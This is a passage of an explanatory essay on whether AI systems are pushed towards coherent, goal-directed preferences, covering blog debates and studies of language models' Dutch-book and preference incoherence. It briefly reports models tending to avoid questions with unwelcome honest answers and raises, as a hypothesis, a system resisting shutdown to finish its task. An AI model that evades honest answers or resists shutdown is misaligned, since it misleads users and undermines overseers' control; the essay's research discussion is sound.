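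Richard Ngo had a more basic complaint about the claim that agents with weak goals have reason to become expected utility maximisers. He didn't know what the claim meant for a real agent, though he didn't consider it false. He compared expected utility to the health points of a computer game character, who dies when the points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, such as that having more is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that they have health points.

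Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, answered that a theory of health points would be a triumph if it told doctors which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed that it could help with that, but not with designing an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and metabolism. He thinks people make a similar mistake when they reason about the design of AI systems in terms of utilities.

Ngo is right that Grace needs a better account of what a preference inside a machine is, since she partly defines preferences by the behaviour they tend to produce. But we can test a rough account without a complete theory. If the gym assistant weighs money differently in each comparison, offering it the same three memberships in a different order should change which one it ends up with.

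### Replicators with conflicting reflexes

Selection could produce coherent behaviour in things that start without goals. *Agency and Coherence*, a self-described speculative blog post, gives a hypothetical example of a population of replicators with random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Some replicators turn A into B, B into C and C back into A, so they use up effort and end up where they started. Others happen to have reflexes that lead to a situation where they can make more copies of themselves, and these become more common.

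This partly answers Shah. The surviving reflexes work together towards a result, and from the outside they look like a goal, although no replicator started with one. But selection removes only the conflicts that reduce the number of copies. If a replicator went round in circles in a situation that it rarely met, or that did not affect its survival, its descendants could keep doing so indefinitely.

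The pressure to be coherent increases once some replicators are coherent, because they can seek out incoherent ones and take their resources. Without such rivals, an incoherent replicator loses only when it happens to meet situations where its incoherence harms it. *Agency and Coherence* notes that most machine learning models train alone, so they face weaker pressure, though it may still accumulate over enough training.

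A commenter on the post points out that coherence can also take time. Suppose one agent never makes a mistake and takes one unit of time for each step of a task. Another makes a mistake on 1 per cent of steps but takes only 0.99 units per step. In a race of 68 steps, the second agent has a 0.99⁶⁸, or 50.5 per cent, chance of making no mistakes and finishing first. The careful agent is the favourite only in longer races. The calculation changes if the careful agent can also profit from its rival's mistakes.

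### Values that depend on context

Even strong pressure towards coherence might not produce a single goal. *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a blog post whose author calls it low-confidence speculation, argues that neither animals nor trained AI systems maximise one fixed utility function. It draws on shard theory, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's proposal that a learning system's values are context-dependent influences on its decisions, which training strengthens or weakens separately. Mammals, for example, seem to value play and friendship for their own sake, although both presumably evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce.

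This example shows that selection for one thing can produce many values, but having many values is not incoherent. Robert can care about both children and old people and still trade between them at a steady rate. His choices conflict only if that rate changes between contexts in a way that doesn't reflect anything he cares about.

Suppose a company trains an AI assistant to book travel and order groceries. It pays $20 to save its owner an hour on a journey, but refuses to pay $5 to save him an hour on the shopping. If he values the two hours equally, he could save the same amount of time for $15 less. Training would correct this only if it compared the two tasks. If it scored each task separately, the assistant could do well on both and keep applying different prices to his time.

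A commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* thinks that agents will tend to resolve the conflicts they notice among things they care about, but will not turn themselves into utility maximisers, because that would require changes that go against their present values. This seems true of people. A woman who discovers that she pays too much to save time on journeys might book slower trains, but few people in her position would decide to put a single price on everything.

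Another commenter replied that such agents could still build a separate machine that maximised utility, however they modified themselves. The post's author answered that people can't design sophisticated AI systems directly and have to find them through processes such as training. The commenter thought engineers could always put an existing AI system inside a loop that generated plans, scored them and carried out the best one. If that works, someone could build a strongly goal-directed system because they wanted one, without any pressure to avoid sure losses.

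### Whether coherence is worth the cost

The philosopher Adam Bales examines the whole argument in *Will AI avoid exploitation?*. Harris explains in a summary of the paper that we could predict how AI systems will behave if three claims were true: that they will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that we can predict what expected utility maximisers will do. Bales rejects all three. His objection to the second is that nobody has found a true money pump for continuity, and his objection to the third is close to Shah's.

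His argument against the first claim adds the most. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce a cycle even when every director is consistent. The cycle arises as it did for the woman whose ranking of three gambles changed with her mood, with three directors in place of her three moods. The example is suggestive, but a board that sticks to its decisions is more like a resolute chooser than a victim of a money pump.

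Bales argues that becoming coherent brings fewer benefits than it seems. There may never be anyone both able and willing to exploit a particular incoherence. Coherent agents can also lose money to fraud, threats or better-informed traders, so a determined opponent may use one of those instead. Engineers might protect a system better by teaching it more about finance than by removing every cycle from its preferences.

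A coherent successor may also do worse by the original system's own standards. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and designs a successor that avoids the cycle by preferring A to C. The successor will pay to swap C for A. The original system prefers C to A, so by its standards the successor is paying for a worse outcome. The original system may therefore have less reason to build a coherent successor than Omohundro supposed.

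Bales ends with a weaker claim that is easier to accept, which is that efforts to make AI systems capable will probably push them towards avoiding exploitation, especially in situations that they face often and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

### Observations that would test the argument

| Claim | Kind of claim | What would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Any agent that does not maximise expected utility is open to a sure loss | Mathematical | A proof that covers agents with gaps in their preferences, or a counterexample |
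| Somebody will exploit the system | Empirical | Trading records in which other parties repeatedly profit from the same inconsistency |
| Training penalises the loss | Empirical | Whether the training score counts losses across several tasks, and whether the inconsistency shrinks as training continues |
| The system can change itself | Empirical | Whether it can alter its own code, memory or training, and whether a correction lasts |
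| The system has goals to begin with | Empirical | Whether it finds another way to the same result when someone blocks its usual one |
| Coherence makes it goal-directed | Mathematically false if any utility function is allowed, otherwise empirical | Whether systems that become more consistent also pursue results more persistently |
| Its goals favour survival and gathering resources | Depends on the goals | Whether it resists a shutdown that would leave its task unfinished |

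The answers will differ between systems. A chat assistant that forgets each conversation may notice a conflict in its answers and correct it, then repeat the conflict with the next user. Any lasting change has to come from its developers, who will make one only if they notice the conflict and care about it. A system that helps to train its own successor is closer to the kind of system Omohundro had in mind, because it could make a correction permanent.

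A program that trades against professionals all day faces the most direct pressure to become coherent, because other traders look for its mistakes and its owner can see the losses in its accounts. We should expect such a program to become coherent about the prices at which it trades, but that pressure would do little to make its answers to other questions coherent.

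## How coherent language models are

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, are convenient subjects for coherence tests because a researcher can ask a model thousands of related questions, each in a fresh session, and check whether the answers fit together. The model has no money at stake and usually answers each question without access to the others, so most of these tests resemble the questionnaire in which someone prices a bet on a home win on one page and a bet on the home team avoiding defeat on another.

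### Fourteen questions about one share

For *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed share and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: a large fall, a small fall, a small rise and a large rise, where "large" meant more than one standard deviation. The ranges and their combinations give 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. They asked about each event in a separate session, repeated this for 100 combinations of share and date, and used the linear program to find the arbitrage profit.

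In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the model gave a small fall a probability of 0.4000, a small rise 0.3833, and a small move in either direction 0.8167. The first two sum to only 0.7833. As with the football match, an opponent can buy a third of a ticket on each part and sell a third of a ticket on the whole. He pays 0.2611, receives 0.2722 and keeps about 0.011, whatever happens to the share price.

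The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Making the probabilities coherent would have required changing at least one of them by an average of about 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and about 20 for Mistral Small 3.2.

The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores, averaged over events, from 0.197 to 0.216. Yet the more coherent models were nearly always more accurate. The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Andrews describes a similar finding by Daniel Paleka and colleagues (2025), who checked forecasts of events against forecasts of their negations and combinations. They found substantial inconsistencies even in models that reason at length before answering, and the more consistent forecasters were also more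 accurate.

Part of this correlation is mathematically inevitable, because incoherence always makes a forecaster less accurate. The Mistral model's incoherence alone must have added at least about 0.003 to its error score, and the scores of the most and least accurate models differed by only 0.019. The rest of the correlation may come from some general ability that improves both coherence and accuracy.

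### Linked events and idle remarks

Andrews and Sarkar ran their other experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, partly because it had seemed unusually coherent in early trials. When they showed it two shares and added questions about both together, such as whether both would fall sharply, the average profit rose by 0.0024, which is more than the model's whole average for a single share. More questions give an opponent more bets to combine, so they also compared sets with equal numbers of questions. Sets whose events were more closely linked logically still produced more incoherence.

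Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added notes such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" to the question. Most of the seven notes made the answers significantly less coherent, and the worst raised the arbitrage profit about tenfold. A user's uninformed guess that the probability was "around 70%" was among the most harmful.

An anchor of this kind can easily break additivity. Suppose a model would give two mutually exclusive events probabilities of 0.4 each and their combination 0.8, but the anchor pulls every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7. The model then gives each event 0.43 and the combination 0.79. The two events now add up to 0.86, so an opponent can make 7 cents on three one-dollar bets, or about 2.3 cents per dollar staked.

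When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single prompt, the incoherence shrank to about the size of rounding errors. List's bidders also became more consistent when they saw both sets of cards. GPT-OSS-120B can evidently make its probabilities add up when the related events are in the same prompt, but that doesn't protect a thousand users who each ask about one event.

Giving the model a count of how often past returns had fallen in each range made it more coherent, but telling it to do the counting itself made it much less coherent.

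### Passing the easier tests

In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues tested the preferences of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, by asking it to divide budgets between two goods or accounts in decisions about risk, time, sharing and food. According to Andrews, its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than people's in comparable experiments.

That model is now far out of date, and a test with two goods is easy to pass. A program that always spent half its budget on each good, without comparing them, would satisfy GARP at any prices, because its purchases maximise the product of the two quantities. With two goods, every inconsistent chain of three or more baskets also contains two baskets that conflict directly, so choices can't be inconsistent only through a longer chain. Andrews accepts that the test had enough power for its original purpose, but suggests that tests with more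 goods may find more to correct.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation. The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. All 12 scored perfectly on avoiding investments with a lower return and higher risk. On transitivity, 11 scored above 0.95 out of 1, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.86.

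The models did worst on two tests of how the list of options affects choices. When offered two identical investments, most models strongly favoured the one in a particular position on the list. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two also changed the odds of choosing one of those two over the other. Scores on the second test ranged from 0.12 to 0.92.

The rule in that test is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, not the independence axiom for lotteries. Here it concerns the odds of choosing one option over another, so a model can break it without changing its ranking. Buchanan and Foster found that the extra option mostly changed how strongly a model preferred one investment. That change matters only when the model is close to indifferent.

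Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes as different as receiving a kayak and global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They found that a utility function could represent the choices, and that larger and more capable models had more coherent preferences.

### When the better option loses

A model that prefers a generator to a bicycle should also prefer an excellent generator to the bicycle. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar built a test on this idea in *Incoherent Values?* (2026). They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and had a language model write seven versions of each, from worst to best. People revised some of the versions, and a second model checked the ranking. The models under test then compared every version with each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair, with each option shown first half the time. A better version should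 win at least as often against a given statement as a worse one.

On average across 16 model set-ups, only 59.5 per cent of these seven-step series passed. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80.1 per cent. Yet when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97 per cent of the time. So they could tell which generator was better, but sometimes chose the ordinary generator over the bicycle and the bicycle over the excellent generator. These three preferences form a cycle, which a trader could use for a money pump.

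The test is strict about dips, since a single small one fails a whole series, but it passes a series that never rises. A model that always picked the first option on the page would win exactly half its comparisons at every level and get a perfect score. At least some of Opus 4.6's high score came from flat results, as its average share of wins hardly changed between the worst versions and the best.

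Reasoning usually helped. With this feature on, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Model | Series that passed, reasoning off | Series that passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Model size was a much poorer guide to coherence. GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full model with reasoning on or off, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small, much older model, passed 60 per cent without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models on the output of larger ones may make them more coherent, but they did not test this.

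Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also found that models with reasoning satisfied completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence more often. In a closer study of one small model, Qwen3-4B, they found that with reasoning on, it gambled almost exactly when the gamble's average payoff was higher than the guaranteed sum. By that rule, it should choose a 10 per cent chance of $100, worth $10 on average, over a guaranteed $5.

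The model may have been doing arithmetic rather than expressing a settled attitude to risk, much like the economists who chose only chips or only juice because they knew this would satisfy GARP. When a prompt told the model to act afraid, it almost stopped gambling, even at good odds.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model's choice in a survey between a kayak and lower poverty has no effect on either. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave choices some consequence. They had twenty models from ten companies choose which of two questions to answer, or which of two pieces of office work to begin, and then start on the one they chose. It is unclear how much a tedious task burdens a language model, if at all, but these choices are closer to real ones than those in most surveys.

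The researchers measured how often choices among three options formed a cycle. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. On the questions tested, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle.

Some models strongly favoured whichever option came in a particular position. Because the order was random, their choices were partly random too. Without these models, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and to −0.25 for office work, and the second figure could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer to keep them in because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it, which is reasonable for anyone who has to rely on a model's choices. But with them included, some of the improvement may only reflect better models no longer choosing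 by position. Choosing by position would have helped models pass the test with seven versions.

More capable models also had stronger preferences. This would reduce cycles even if their underlying rankings were no more consistent, because a model is less likely to reverse a choice by accident when it clearly prefers one option.

A language model's preferences may not predict what it will work for. Wang and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use models' preferences to get better work out of them and found no reliable effect. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Shen, Clark and Mitra that found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they choose. People who would rather have a holiday than a kayak will usually work harder for the holiday. If language models don't work harder for what they prefer, a consistent ranking of outcomes is weak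 evidence that they pursue those outcomes as goals.

### Few cycles, many reversals

The results on preferences can all be right, even though they seem to conflict. When a test uses a fixed list of very different outcomes, most options are far apart in value, so an occasional error rarely creates a cycle. Any stable ranking also passes such a test, even one that puts an excellent generator below an ordinary one. The test with seven versions adds options that differ only slightly, and the model must rank them by the feature that makes one better than another.

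Each series has six steps from one version to the next, so a model has six chances to fail. If each step had an independent 8 per cent chance of a reversal, the chance of passing all six would be 0.92⁶, or about 61 per cent, close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues found. A model could therefore get more than nine steps in ten right and still fail about two-fifths of the series.

The findings about scale may conflict partly because the researchers compared different things. Ajayi and colleagues compared three sizes of GPT-5.4 with the same reasoning setting, while Wang and colleagues compared models of very different ages and abilities. The six least capable models in their sample ran without reasoning, and the six most capable could all use it. Some of the coherence that Wang and colleagues attribute to capability may therefore come from reasoning.

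### Two ways to ask about a hotel room

Companies may soon let AI agents shop for customers, and an agent might use a language model to estimate how much a customer would pay for each option. Suppose the model's estimates are $220 for room A, which costs $150, and $300 for room B, which costs $200. Room A would leave her $70 better off and room B $100, so the price of B could rise by $30 before she was indifferent between them. If the model outputs $10 when asked directly how far the price could rise, no single set of values fits all its answers.

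Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. They gave each model nine short descriptions of a customer's tastes, three for each kind of purchase, and asked every question 15 times. For each description, they looked for the utility function that best fitted the average answers, allowing any value for each item.

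For five of the six models, no utility function fitted the answers given for any of the nine customers, even allowing for random variation. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, none fitted for four of the customers. The typical misfit was 2 to 6 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, but 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. In 2 to 12.5 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, the answers to the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers, so an agent's booking could depend on how its designer had phrased the question.

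Small inconsistencies can also add up. In another test, Ford and colleagues split the change from one offer to another into small steps and summed the answers. The total was further from the direct answer with 8 or 16 steps than with 2.

These tests assume that a dollar is worth the same to the customer however much she has already spent, and they don't include people for comparison. People would probably fail them too, since they often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. An agent whose answers contradict each other may still represent its customer at least as well as her own answers would.

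Averaging answers to repeated questions doesn't remove the incoherence. Ford and colleagues found discrepancies that remained after averaging 15 answers. In the tests on share returns, 95 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical all five times, so averaging made only a modest difference. Much of the incoherence in these tests is therefore systematic. A trader who finds a contradiction can use it again, which makes this incoherence easier to exploit than that of the woman whose ranking changed with her mood.

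Random variation still matters for some models. Qwen 3.6 27B had the largest misfit for hotels but failed the fewest statistical tests, probably because its answers varied so much that real discrepancies were harder to detect.

### Training against a bookmaker

Language models first learn by predicting text, which does not necessarily push them towards coherence. Dragonevskiy (2026) proves this in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* with a simple case. Two authors write equal amounts of text and disagree about some claim. The one who accepts it writes formally 60 per cent of the time, and the one who rejects it does so 40 per cent of the time.

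If people give a claim a probability of 0.6 when asked formally and 0.4 when asked informally, a model that has learned to predict their text perfectly will do the same. If the model trades at those probabilities, an opponent can ask informally to buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 40 cents, then ask formally to sell it back for 60 cents. The opponent keeps 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model won't remove the gap, because both answers correctly predict what people would write. But the style of a question has no bearing on whether the claim is true, so the answers are a poor guide to the claim itself.

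The proof covers only training by prediction, but developers give chat assistants further training. Andrews mentions a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also made its forecasts more consistent, although the training did not reward consistency. This supports the tendency reading, that behaviour moves towards coherence, but the pressure came from rewards for accuracy rather than from losing money to a bookie.

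Andrews proposes training models directly for coherence. Developers would generate sets of related questions and penalise the model for the arbitrage profit its probabilities allow, or for the amount by which the CCEI of its purchases falls short of 1. A third penalty would use a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito to test beliefs and preferences together in choices between investments. These penalties don't require correct answers or human ratings, so developers could produce many questions cheaply.

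Andrews would draw the prices at random, because the CCEI can miss violations in which two baskets cost exactly the same, and random prices make such ties practically impossible. He also suggests checking consistency within one role at a time, since there is no reason to expect the same answers from a model asked to play a cautious saver and then a gambler.

Dragonevskiy tested a penalty of this kind on small models. Before the extra training, an opponent could make a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked by asking about a claim and its negation, or by asking the same question in different formats. Training against a simulated bookmaker cut the profit from negations about a hundredfold, but half the training runs produced models that gave uninformative answers. A model can rule out a guaranteed profit by giving every claim and its negation a probability of 0.5, whatever it has learned.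 Adding a penalty for inaccurate probabilities prevented this without reducing the model's accuracy at its tasks.

In a larger, seven-billion-parameter model, the profit fell almost to zero, but the model also became nearly certain of most of its answers. Probabilities of 1 and 0 are coherent even when they are wrong. The study is a single-author preprint that covers only small models, so it is better evidence of how a coherence penalty can go wrong than of how well it would work in a leading system.

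A model that passed every test could still have terrible beliefs and utilities, as Andrews says of his own proposal. All 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Making that preference more consistent would not help someone who needs an honest answer. If Grace is right that removing internal conflicts makes an agent more effective, a coherence penalty could make a model with bad goals more dangerous.

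Developers therefore have to choose the goals separately. Buchanan and Foster did this in a narrow case when they trained a model towards several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices between investments closely matched those levels. They could do this because they had a formula for the preference they wanted, but nobody has a formula for most of what people want from an AI system.
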